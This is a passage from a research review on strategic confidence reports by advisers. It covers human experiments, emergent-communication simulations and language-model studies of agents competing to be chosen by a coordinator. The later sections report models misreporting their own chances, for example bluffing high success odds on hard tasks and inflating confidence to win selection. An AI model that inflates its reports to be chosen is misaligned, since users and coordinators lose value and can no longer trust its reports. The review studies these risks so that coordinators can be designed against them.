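Kurvers and colleagues tested the strategy in experiments with 802 people, who played the client for 20 rounds. One programmed adviser was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when ignored and faced with weak evidence, it recommended the less likely color with medium confidence. Clients saw both recommendations and the outcome in every round. They generally chose the strategic adviser more often as the game went on, especially when the evidence was weak. Groups of five that voted and pairs that discussed the choice did the same. However, the trend was not significant in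 one experiment with 45 people and the weakest possible evidence, and it disappeared for stronger evidence when the researchers didn't pay clients for winning bets.

Clients were most likely to switch advisers after losing a bet that the ignored adviser had opposed. They didn't lose money by switching, because both advisers followed the evidence once chosen. But the honest adviser lost clients, and the ignored adviser's reports became misleading. Such reports would do more damage to a coordinator that averages all its agents' reports than to one that follows a single agent.

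### When confident advisers are exposed

Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) gave people hypothetical examples of eyewitness testimony. An error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a less confident witness's, according to the summary in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). Tenney and colleagues concluded that people assume confidence is justified until they can check it, then judge how well it matches accuracy.

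Sah and colleagues tested this with real rewards for accuracy. In their first experiment, 184 people estimated weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice and could then revise their estimates. The researchers told participants that their adviser, who was fictional, had seen a full-body picture. Each adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and claimed either about 95% or about 30% confidence. Participants learned the true weight after each of the five.

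Among inaccurate advisers, the confident ones received an average credibility rating of 2.23 out of 5 and the modest ones 2.84. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones averaged 4.00 and the modest ones 3.67. The large penalty for confident errors makes sense. If an adviser's claims were calibrated, five errors in a row would happen about once in three million sets of five at 95% confidence, but about one time in six at 30%.

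An adviser who reports 30% confidence and is right five times in a row is also badly calibrated, but people barely minded. In a second experiment with the same kind of immediate feedback, accurate advisers lost no significant credibility by understating their confidence. Cichlids, by contrast, attacked in response to understated signals as well as overstated ones.

Sah and colleagues measured influence separately from credibility, as how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice. In the first experiment, people moved 84% of the way toward accurate advisers and 54% of the way toward inaccurate ones. Stated confidence had no significant effect on influence, and confident advisers who were wrong were not significantly less influential than modest ones who were wrong. An adviser who cared only about being followed would therefore have lost little by exaggerating, even with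 every error exposed.

Smaller exaggerations are harder to notice. In an experiment by Price and Stone (2004), as Sah and colleagues describe it, two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. They always predicted the same direction, but one added 15 percentage points of confidence. People preferred the more confident adviser even though they saw the outcomes of 24 predictions. That is a small number for detecting a 15-point exaggeration. For example, if an adviser says 80% when 65% is correct, it takes about 50 outcomes, on average, before the record is 20 times more likely under 65% than under 80%.

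### When checking costs something

In the second experiment, Sah and colleagues split 377 people into three groups. One group got free feedback on their adviser's accuracy after each of five photographs, one never got feedback, and one could buy it each time for a lottery ticket. The table shows how far people moved toward the advice.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Modest adviser | Significant difference |
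|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | Yes |

People without feedback could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, so they relied on the advisers' confidence. When feedback was for sale, 44% of participants bought it at least once, but they bought it at only 22% of opportunities. The price was high, since participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

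Participants also checked confident advisers less often than modest ones, buying feedback an average of 0.63 times versus 1.58. Advisers who exaggerated therefore gained influence and made their errors less likely to be discovered. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way toward confident advisers and 42% of the way toward modest ones. There was no such difference among buyers, but they chose to check, so they may have been more skeptical to begin with.

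More recent work suggests that receivers vary in how they judge confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. People may also give good advice too little weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), 46 participants gave more weight to better advisers, but on average moved less than halfway toward the advice of the most accurate ones. A competent adviser who expects this has a reason to exaggerate, even when adviser and receiver both want the right answer.

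### Confidence matching

Partners who work together often move toward a shared level of stated confidence, which researchers call confidence matching. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2017 experiment by Bang and colleagues that introduced the idea. Each partner answered alone and rated their confidence, and a computer adopted the answer with the higher rating as the joint decision. Partners' ratings became more similar than those of people working in isolation, especially when the partners received feedback. Matching produced the most accurate decisions when partners had similar ability and helped less when their abilities differed.

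Using the same confidence scale can help when a pair follows its more confident partner. Suppose each partner finds half of the questions easy and half hard, independently of the other, and is right 80% of the time on easy ones and 60% on hard ones. If one reports 0.8 and 0.6 while the other reports 0.95 and 0.85, the pair always follows the second partner and is right 70% of the time, no better than either partner alone. If both use the same two figures, the pair follows whichever partner finds the question easy and is right 75% of the time.

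Suppose one partner is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, while the other is right 65% and 55% of the time. If both report honestly, the weaker partner's highest report, 0.65, is below the better partner's lowest, 0.70, so the pair always follows the better partner and is right 80% of the time. If they match their figures, the pair follows the weaker partner whenever only that partner finds the question easy, and in half of the ties. The pair's accuracy falls to about 74%. The shared figure for an easy question now means a 90% chance of being right when one partner reports it and a 65% chance when the other does, but the reports look the same.

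Groups may hide differences in ability even without matching. The 2021 paper *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* reports that real groups weight their members' answers more equally than ideal confidence weighting would.

Blanchard and colleagues tested confidence matching in 105 pairs who answered general knowledge questions. Partners either worked alone, saw each other's answers and confidence ratings on a screen, or talked and agreed on an answer. Their confidence converged quickly both on screen and in conversation, but this convergence predicted gains in accuracy only on screen. Talking produced the most accurate decisions, and matching did not explain the gain, possibly because partners who talk can question each other's reasoning and don't have to rely on a confidence rating.

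Matching can also raise confidence overall. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that the less confident partner usually raises their confidence more than the more confident partner lowers theirs. Several earlier studies found that working in pairs raised confidence without improving accuracy.

### Whether feedback stops inflation

Feedback can quickly change how receivers treat an adviser. In the weight-guessing experiments, five rounds were enough for people to lower their opinion of confident advisers who were always wrong. Their overconfidence was easier to detect than that of most real advisers, few of whom are wrong every time while claiming 95% confidence.

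The experiments with real advisers give little reason to expect feedback to make advisers more honest. In the urn game, everyone saw the result of each of the 130 to 280 rounds, yet advisers overstated their confidence on average. In Moore's market, buyers took past errors into account, but the advisers' claims still escalated. These advisers had good reason to keep making bold claims, since clients rewarded the ones that turned out right and the advisers were competing to be chosen.

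None of these experiments varied how long feedback took to arrive. But a client still waiting for results is in the same position as the people who received no feedback, who moved almost all the way toward confident advisers. If a coordinator has to choose agents many times before it learns the first outcome, agents that inflate their reports can be chosen every time.

### What carries over to software agents

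The incentive to contradict a leading rival comes from the client's rule rather than from human psychology, and in most of the urn experiments the client was a program. Any coordinator that follows only its top-rated agent could create the same incentive. A coordinator can more easily avoid the human habit of checking modest advisers and trusting confident ones, because it can choose at random which reports to check.

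Shame is less likely to carry over to AI agents. Socially anxious advisers competed less for influence. In the laboratory test of reputational cheap talk by Meloso and colleagues, a large share of reports were truthful even when lying would have paid better. Designers cannot assume that an agent trained to be selected will show the same restraint.

Reputation also restrains people because others will recognize them next time. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, found that leaders of an experimental joint venture held back from recommending investments that might have been profitable, to protect their credibility. Software agents have the same reason for restraint only if they keep a stable identity.

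A coordinator's stored records would help against strategic contradiction. In the study by Kurvers and colleagues, clients reacted strongly to the latest round, so one lucky contradiction could win them over. A coordinator could instead pool all the reports in which an agent contradicted the leader. If the agent claims 80% confidence in outcomes that have a 40% chance, it takes about eight such reports, on average, before the record is 20 times more likely under a 40% chance than under an 80% chance.

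## Simulations: learning agents that develop their own signals

In research on emergent communication, a simulated sender and receiver start with meaningless symbols and learn from reward how to use them. Human advisers already share a language with their clients, and many are reluctant to lie, but simulated agents can start with no shared language and no reluctance to lie. If they develop a signaling convention even though the sender could gain by misleading the receiver, it can't be the result of habit or conscience.

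### Learning a code from reward

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical game. Two agents see the same few objects. The speaker knows which one is the target and sends a single symbol, and the listener then points to an object. Both get a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise.

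At first the speaker picks symbols at random. If it uses symbol 7 for a red object and the listener happens to point to that object, the speaker becomes more likely to use 7 for red objects again. After a wrong guess, the listener learns what the target was and links the symbol to that object. Over many games, a population of such agents develops a shared vocabulary. Toquebiau and colleagues found that the more widely agents share a vocabulary, the easier it is to learn.

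Agents can do well in such a game even if they give the same symbol different meanings. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) puts the sender and receiver in separate environments, where agents can learn to coordinate without being understood. It therefore measures coordination and shared interpretation separately.

### Selfish agents in a negotiation

In these games, both agents always receive the same reward, so the speaker has no reason to mislead. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues tried a game with conflicting interests. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. They take turns making proposals until one accepts, and they get nothing if they run out of turns.

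One game had four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A pepper was worth 1 point to agent A, a cherry 7 and a strawberry 9. Agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. The division with the highest combined score gives A the cherries and B everything else, for a total of 73 points. If A took everything, the total would be 48.

Some pairs couldn't see each other's proposals but could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk. When each agent earned only its own points, pairs with this channel mostly repeated a single symbol and reached 75% of the best possible total, compared with 77% for pairs with no channel at all. Pairs rewarded for their joint total reached 99% with the symbols and 95% without them.

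Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also suspected that selfish agents might do better in repeated games, where one agent could punish another for a misleading message.

### How much conflict a code can survive

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) challenged this conclusion in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, using a game in which they could set the exact level of conflict. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target is always *b* degrees further around, but the receiver can't see either target. The sender sends one symbol, the receiver picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

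At *b* = 0°, the two agents have identical interests. At 180°, their targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so any move toward one target is an equal move away from the other. A receiver that learns nothing from the symbol can only guess, so each agent's loss averages 90°. If the average losses are below 90°, the symbol must have conveyed some information.

The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks at seven levels of conflict, from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. The networks communicated less information as the conflict grew. At 120°, the exchange became chaotic and conveyed almost nothing, and at 180°, the symbols were uninformative after some early instability. These are the best results from 100 combinations of settings at each level, so they show what such agents can learn, which may be more than they usually learn.

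A simple calculation suggests why communication became difficult. If the receiver works out the sender's target exactly, it adds *b* and picks its own target, so the sender loses *b*. If the receiver guessed instead, the sender would lose 90° on average, so the sender prefers to be understood when *b* is 60° but not when *b* is 120°. In the 120° case, each would lose only 60° if the receiver chose the point halfway between their targets, but nothing commits the receiver to doing so.

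The agents generally didn't settle on a fixed code. In the static theory, each interval must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias. This can't hold all the way around a circle, so the agents could never reach a stable set of intervals. They still kept their losses low at moderate levels of conflict while their codes kept changing.

### Communication and manipulation

Adding up the two losses can hide a one-sided outcome. When Noukhovitch and colleagues let the sender transmit a number instead of a symbol, the combined loss fell, which counts as better communication by the usual measure. But when the two agents' targets were 120° or 150° apart, the receiver hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender usually lost close to the full distance, more than it would have lost by sending noise.

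Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation. They use "communication" only for exchanges of information that leave both sides better off than they would be without any exchange. In their example, the receiver exploits the sender, but a sender can also manipulate a receiver.

They suggest choosing the training runs with the lowest sum of squared losses, which favors an even split of the loss. At 120°, losses of 120° and 0° have the same sum as two losses of 60°, but their squares sum to 14,400 instead of 7,200. This is only a rule of thumb, so researchers still need to check that both agents benefit.

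The one-sided result may also have had a technical cause. The sender drew its number from a bell curve and had to learn how wide to make the curve. When the researchers changed how the sender learned the width, the losses became much more even and the agents did much better at 120° and 150°. The breakdown at 120° with symbols is therefore not a general limit on communication under conflict.

A coordinator might want to learn more from an agent's reports than the agent would like. But if the agent does worse as a result, it has a reason to make its reports less informative, and it may do so if it learns well enough.

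### An agent that gains from silence

Noukhovitch and colleagues also repeated the negotiation experiment. In their version, agent A took most of the value when the agents couldn't communicate, and letting them exchange symbols changed almost nothing. They couldn't reproduce the original result with symbols, even with help from the original researchers.

One experiment tested whether the agents had failed to learn a code or had learned to stay silent. It made communication very easy, since each agent only had to choose which parts of its proposal to reveal. Agent B tended to reveal its proposals, while Agent A learned to hide everything. A was already winning, and it did worse when the agents could see each other's proposals.

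The researchers then changed how a game ended. Instead of just accepting an offer, an agent had to repeat the other's last proposal exactly. This made silence bad for both agents, and both earned more with the symbols than without a channel, although their rewards fluctuated and stayed fairly low. So selfishness alone had not prevented communication in the original game. An AI agent that a coordinator already chooses by default may likewise have no reason to make its confidence reports informative.

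Agents may also stay silent because they don't need messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) describes games with fixed payoffs in which agents never learned to communicate, apparently because they could adapt directly to each other's actions.

The success in the negotiation game required a change to its rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, to show the limits of messages alone. In one equilibrium, each driver chooses at random, and their combined payoff is 2.67 points below the best cooperative outcome. A mediator that privately recommends a move to each driver can recover at most 1.17 of those points, and a designer has to change the game to recover the rest. The paper also warns that a learning aid can steer agents away from babbling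 without removing it as an equilibrium, so a result obtained with such an aid doesn't solve the original game.

### A learning sender with shared interests

Calvano and colleagues return to the Crawford and Sobel game, in which a receiver tries to match a hidden number *q* that the sender knows. Their motivating example is a rental platform that suggests daily prices to hosts, but *q* could also be an AI agent's chance of being right. The sender uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. It keeps a table with a row for each value of *q* and a column for each message, and each entry is a running average payoff for sending that message at that value. In the simulations, each update sets the entry to 95% of its old value plus 5% of the latest payoff. The sender mostly picks messages with high entries but sometimes tries others at random.

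In the basic version, the receiver doesn't need to learn, because it always has access to how the sender currently uses each message. It responds to each message with the average value of *q* among the cases where the sender sends that message.

Suppose the sender and receiver have the same interests and the sender starts by choosing messages at random, so the receiver always responds with 0.5. By chance, the sender then uses one message slightly more often when *q* is 0.2. The receiver's response to that message falls a little below 0.5, which gives a higher reward when *q* is 0.2 and a lower one when it is 0.8. The sender therefore uses the message more at 0.2 and less at 0.8, so the response falls further, and the small chance difference grows into a code.

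Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 possible values of *q*, any code the sender settles on achieves at least 98% of the possible gain over no communication. This minimum approaches 100% as the number of values grows. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the final codes achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of that gain.

None of these codes was perfect, even though neither side gained from misleading the other. The sender's experiments were part of the cause. Suppose it picks a random message 10% of the time. The receiver then reads the message for 0.9 as 0.86, because that message is sometimes random, and reads the message for 0.95 as 0.905. When the true value is 0.9, the sender does better by sending the message for 0.95, because 0.905 is closer to 0.9 than 0.86 is. A cautious receiver can therefore cause a sender to exaggerate even when the sender gains only from the receiver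 being accurate. The sender experiments most at the start, and the habits it forms then can persist after the experiments have become rare.

Agents that reduced their experimentation very slowly nearly always developed a perfect code when their interests were shared. With a biased sender, slowing the reduction eventually lowered the sender's payoff, so a designer who doesn't know whether interests conflict can't choose a rate that is best in both cases.

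### How meanings slide when the sender is biased

When the sender wants the receiver to choose *q* + *b*, the static theory predicts that messages will reveal only which interval *q* falls in. Calvano and colleagues prove that a Q-learning sender can't settle on any such equilibrium if the bias *b* is more than half the distance between neighboring values of *q*, or 0.025 when there are 21 values.

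The reason is that an equilibrium with a few intervals leaves some messages unused. The sender still occasionally sends them at random, so they reveal nothing about *q* and the receiver responds with 0.5. In the two-interval equilibrium for *b* = 0.1, the receiver responds with 0.65 when *q* is 0.4, but the sender wants 0.5 and can get it by sending an unused message. If the sender instead spreads the same interval over several messages, small differences between them grow, as they do under babbling.

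Instead, the agents' behavior cycles. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender kept using the same message or few messages for groups of high values. Below a cutoff, it used nearly separate messages for each value but kept changing them.

This simplified example shows one turn of the cycle with 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a bias of 0.1. The sender starts with the code in the second column.

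| Value of *q* | Message before | Message after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 0.1 | B | C |
| 0.2 | C | D |
| 0.3 | D | E |
| 0.4 | E | F |
| 0.5 | F | A |
| 0.6 to 1 | G | G |

1. The receiver reads every message correctly, so it responds to B with 0.1. At 0, the sender wants 0.1, so it learns to send B instead of A. For the same reason, it moves up one message at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.
2. The receiver adjusts. B now means 0, C means 0.1, and so on. F stands for both 0.4 and 0.5, so the receiver responds to it with 0.45.
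3. The sender no longer uses A except at random, so the receiver treats A as uninformative and responds with 0.5.
4. At 0.5, the sender wants 0.6. F now gets it only 0.45 and G would get it 0.8, so A is the best choice. Once the sender has switched, A means 0.5 and F means 0.4.

Each value below the cutoff again has its own message, but A now has the highest of the six meanings instead of the lowest. The sender can now gain by moving up again, and after six turns the original code returns. In the actual simulations, the changes overlap and some values briefly share a message. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator.

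The values from 0.6 to 1 stay pooled throughout. At 0.6, the sender wants 0.7, and the 0.8 it gets from G is closer to that than anything else it could get. If *q* is an agent's chance of being right, a coordinator could tell weak answers apart but not strong ones.

### Why sliding messages stay informative

In an equilibrium with a biased sender, neighboring values have to share messages. In the cycle, they don't have to. The sender keeps switching to messages that stand for higher values, but the receiver corrects its interpretation each time, and most values keep separate messages.

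In the example with 11 values, the best fixed set of intervals uses one message for 0, another for 0.1 to 0.4 and a third for 0.5 to 1. The receiver's average squared error is about 0.020, compared with 0.100 if it learns nothing. With either code in the table, the error falls to about 0.009, and the sender's average loss falls by the same amount. In all the simulations with a bias, Calvano and colleagues found that both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

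Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Elliott Wagner that agents whose strategies never settle can keep exchanging partial information in a zero-sum signaling game, where their interests are completely opposed.

A coordinator that pooled its records over a full cycle would find all the messages equally uninformative. In the example, each of the messages from A to F spends one turn at each value from 0 to 0.5, so the long-run average behind each is 0.25. The coordinator has to weight recent reports heavily to see that each message is informative at any given time.

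Unlike these symbols, confidence figures already have a natural meaning. Calvano and colleagues tried versions in which the sender incurred a small penalty for departing from the natural meaning, or in which some receivers took messages at face value. The general patterns stayed the same, and the sender tended to adopt the natural vocabulary.

### Receivers that have to catch up

These results depend on the receiver keeping up with the sender. Calvano and colleagues extend their proofs to a receiver that learns, but only if it learns faster than the sender. In the example, a receiver one turn behind would overrate the sender by 0.1, exactly the amount the sender wants, at every value from 0 to 0.4.

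The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that a slow receiver would make communication worse. The sender would keep adjusting to outdated responses and might exaggerate more and more, until the cycle grew wider or collapsed into babbling. A coordinator that collects confidence reports may need nearly 70 scored answers to notice that an agent's "0.9" has come to mean 0.8, so it is a slow receiver if the agent changes its reports faster than that.

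In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated a version in which both sides use Q-learning. They used six values of *q*, six messages and 11 possible responses, and ran 1,000 simulations at each level of bias. The agents nearly always settled close to an equilibrium instead of cycling.

The agents conveyed less information as the bias grew, but they still conveyed a substantial amount whenever an informative equilibrium existed. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. With values 0.2 apart, full honesty is an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1, but the agents reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they were already using the coarser code that is the best possible for biases just above 0.1.

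The two studies may differ because of how the receiver treats unused messages. In the simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, the receiver learned to respond to unused messages in ways that gave the sender no incentive to use them. In the study by Calvano and colleagues, the receiver always reads a message sent only at random as 0.5, which keeps giving the sender an incentive to use such messages. A coordinator that treats an unfamiliar report as average could create the same incentive, while one that treats it as a bad sign might not.

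These results are mildly encouraging about slower receivers, since communication survived when the receiver also had to learn by trial and error. But in one case, when low values of *q* were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

### Rivalry between teams

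Some studies find that competition improves communication, but the competition is between teams, not between the agents who communicate. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, had two teams play a question-and-answer game. In each team, one agent sees an object, and the other asks questions in symbols and has to name two of the object's attributes, such as color and shape. Teammates share a reward. If only one team answers correctly, the other receives ten times the usual penalty for a wrong answer.

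The first team to answer every training question correctly counted as the winner. When the teams competed and could also overhear each other, winners got 78% of new questions right, compared with 46% for a single team trained alone. Part of this gap comes from counting only the winner, since the better of two independently trained teams averaged 58%. Losing teams got 28%, compared with 38% for the weaker of two independent teams. The average over both teams therefore rose only from 48% to 53%, and results varied widely between runs.

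The sender in this game never gains by misleading its receiver, because they win or lose together. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that the teams are in effect helping each other learn, since they don't compete for the same reward. The study is therefore relevant to two companies whose multi-agent systems compete for customers. It doesn't address agents within one system that compete to be chosen by a coordinator. In that case the coordinator is the receiver, and each sender gains by persuading it.

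### When the hidden fact is the sender's own reliability

In all these simulations, the sender is given the exact hidden fact, whether it is a point on a circle, the value of some fruit or the number *q*. To report its confidence, a sender has to estimate its own chance of being right. The Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues is closer to this case because its sender reports on its own chance of success. But in their experiments the sender is a language model for which "high confidence" already has a meaning, not a learner that starts with meaningless symbols.

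The simulations also leave out reputation. Each round has a new hidden fact, and the agents don't remember earlier rounds. An agent's reliability is partly a lasting trait, so a report about one task can change how the receiver reads the next one.

Feedback may be a bigger difference. Arghal and colleagues note that most research on reputation assumes the receiver learns about the sender no matter what the receiver decides. A coordinator often sees results only from the agents it selects, so if it stops selecting agents that send a certain message, it stops learning what that message means. In the cycle above, message A could rise from the bottom because the receiver noticed that the sender had stopped using it for low values. A coordinator that never selected agents that sent A might keep treating it as a bad sign. Agents could not then reuse abandoned messages and might all send the highest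 ones.

The simulations of conflict between sender and receiver also have only one sender. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports good results with a learning method for self-interested senders, and describes the more general case as a game among senders signaling to the same receiver. If a coordinator selects the agent with the highest report, each agent's best message depends on what its rivals send. Single-sender simulations can't show whether this rivalry would make the meanings of signals shift faster or lead every agent to report the highest confidence.

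## Language-model experiments: agents rewarded for being chosen

Unlike the simulated agents, language models already use phrases such as "90% sure" roughly as people do, so they don't have to invent a signaling convention. Experiments can therefore test whether an incentive makes their reports depart from a meaning that sender and receiver already share. The cleanest experiments keep the task and the evidence fixed and change only what the model gains from its report.

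### A model that knows its own chances

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's role in the Confidence Game. They told it that its chance of success on the current task was either 0.85 or 0.15, so it did not have to estimate the chance itself, and it had to report one of those two figures to the user. It earned a fee whenever the user delegated the task. The researchers varied how honest and how capable the user believed the agent to be, and how much the current round's fee counted relative to the next round's. They collected 20 reports on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones in each of 100 settings.

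The model reported a 0.85 chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks, where it knew its chance was 0.15. In 75 of the 100 settings, it bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks. It almost never understated its chance, reporting 0.85 on 98.3% of the easy tasks. On 31 of the 33 easy tasks where it reported 0.15, it expected the low report to earn it more in the next round, which fits the motive of avoiding a visible failure.

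The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the current fee had its highest weight, a strategic agent should have bluffed on every hard task in the 16 combinations of beliefs that left the user willing to trust a high report. The model bluffed on 71.6% of those tasks.

The model had to state the payoffs it expected from each report before choosing one, so the researchers could look for why it held back. When the expected totals differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95% of the time. But in settings where the user was certain to accept a high report, it put the chance of acceptance at only 68% on average. Where the next fee was also certain, it expected less than half of that fee. The model wrote these figures in the same response as its report, so they may partly be rationalizations. Taken at face value, they suggest that it held back because it misread the user, and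 that a model that understood the user better would bluff more.

### The same incentive on real questions

In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances. Arghal and colleagues made 1,088 comparisons using 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some several times. The model answered each question and gave its confidence twice, once when asked plainly and once inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
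|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers with confidence of 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only a little over a third of the increase came from higher reported confidence, and the rest came from less accurate answers. The researchers shortened the game prompt, lifted its length limit and removed its instruction to reason, but accuracy still fell each time, and they couldn't identify the cause. The doubling therefore overstates how much the incentive changed the reports.

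The loss of discrimination is stronger evidence of distorted reporting. The confidence gap between right and wrong answers fell by half, so a coordinator would have had more trouble picking out the right ones. The model also stopped using most of the scale. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 1, and 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% when the researchers asked plainly. This resembles the pooling at the top of the scale in Kartik's model.

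When the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported 0.6 or more in the game 65% of the time. Some of these reports might have risen even if the model had been asked again without any incentive, because an unusually low first report tends to be followed by a higher one.

### What the misreporting costs the user

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose if agents reported as the model did. With the earlier payoffs (10 for success, 5 for her own effort and a fee of 1), she gains 2.5 on average by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 4.5 by delegating a hard one.

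Suppose also that half of all agents are honest and the others bluff on 56% of hard tasks, so that 28% of hard tasks come with a high report. If half of the tasks are easy, fully honest agents would earn her 1.25 per task. The bluffs reduce that by 0.63, or about half. Knowing about the bluffs doesn't help her, because she can't tell which high reports are false, and she still earns more by accepting high reports than by rejecting them.

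If only 30% of the tasks are easy, a user would gain 0.75 per task from fully honest agents, but the bluffs reduce this by 0.88. A user who believes every report therefore ends up 0.13 per task worse off than with no agent. A user who understands how the agents report stops delegating and avoids this loss, but she still misses the 0.75 she would have gained from honest agents.

The 68% loss given in the first section is for a user who believed every report, averaged over two rounds and all the measured settings. Of that loss, 71% (about 48% of the potential gains) was unrecoverable even for a well-informed user. The unrecoverable share rose from 59% when the user thought only one agent in ten was honest to 95% when she thought nine in ten were. As in the first example, a trusting user has good reason to accept high reports even when she knows some are bluffs.

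These figures depend on two assumptions. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always report high confidence in the second round, where 66% of the believing user's loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, but when they told the model in 20 settings that it was a less able agent, it bluffed 11 percentage points less often.

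The loss also depends on how many agents are able. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed their reports would break even only if at least 64% of the agents were able. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36% of the potential gains.

### Six agents and two places

Zhou and colleagues tested direct competition between agents, which The Confidence Game does not include. Six agents competed for two places, trying to get their search results used to answer a web query. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers fixed each agent's search results, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence report under three conditions. The neutral condition offered no reward. The selection-only condition rewarded agents for winning a place, and the third condition added a Brier score to that reward.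 Each condition produced 1,200 reports on 200 queries.

| Condition | Average shift from neutral | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The neutral condition matters because simply asking again changed reports by 0.185 on average. Without that condition, some of this ordinary variation could have been mistaken for strategic reporting.

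The eligible agents are those whose initial confidence was too low to win a place. Since only two agents can win, the crossing rate of 95.8% must be the share of eligible agents that passed the cutoff set by the initial reports, whether or not they won. Once nearly everyone has passed it, the order of the inflated reports decides who wins. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the result if every agent sent the report that was best for itself. On a measure where a perfect ranking of documents scores 1, selection by initial confidence scored 0.453 and selection by these reports scored 0.274.

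The Brier score cut the average rise by about two-thirds, but its penalty was too small to make honesty the best strategy. A place was worth 1 point, and the score had a weight of 1. An agent with a 0.3 chance that reports 0.8 lowers its expected score by (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.25, and gains 1 if the lie wins it a place. Because reports run from 0 to 1, no lie can lower the expected score by more than 1 point. An agent that cared only about points would therefore have exaggerated whenever that could win it a place, so the models showed more restraint than the payoffs required.

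The models seem to have shown that restraint partly because they didn't work out the payoffs. In another test with the same scoring rule, the researchers gave the models a table with the expected payoff of every available report, and the crossing rate was 75.3%. The models could also see their rivals' reports in that test, which may explain some of the increase.

Better-calibrated agents still have an incentive to inflate their confidence. DeepSeek's initial estimates had a Brier score of 0.138, while those of the two Qwen models were above 0.5. When a program chose the report that maximized each agent's reward under the Brier condition, it moved DeepSeek's reports by 0.668 on average and the Qwen models' by about 0.2. A program made these choices, so they are not evidence that DeepSeek is more inclined to deceive. Zhou and colleagues point out that the change depends on how far an agent's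 initial estimate is from the cutoff. An agent that correctly gives a weak answer a low estimate has to exaggerate more to win.

### Exaggeration that a receiver can subtract

Models don't always exaggerate in ways that destroy information. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role in the Crawford and Sobel game, with biases from 0 to 0.12, and collected more than 39,000 messages.

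The models usually reported *q* + *b*, the true value plus their bias, rather than an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Even at a bias of 0.12, where the best equilibrium has just two intervals, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as that equilibrium would. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

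A receiver that knows *b* can subtract it and recover *q*, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. The models were informatively honest but not literally honest. The task gave them no reason to exaggerate further, unlike a contest in which agents only want to be selected.

A lack of strategic skill doesn't fully explain the models' openness. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has, the four models with extended reasoning correctly stated one of those intervals in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. But the researchers fitted the receiver's interpretation to each model's actual messages, so a sender in this game does best by revealing *q*, not by being vague. The study therefore can't show what these models would do if vague reports were rewarded more.

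Strategic misreporting can also fail. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted under several matching rules. They could manipulate the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to agents who rank an option first. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them with a worse match.

### Claims made to win buyers and voters

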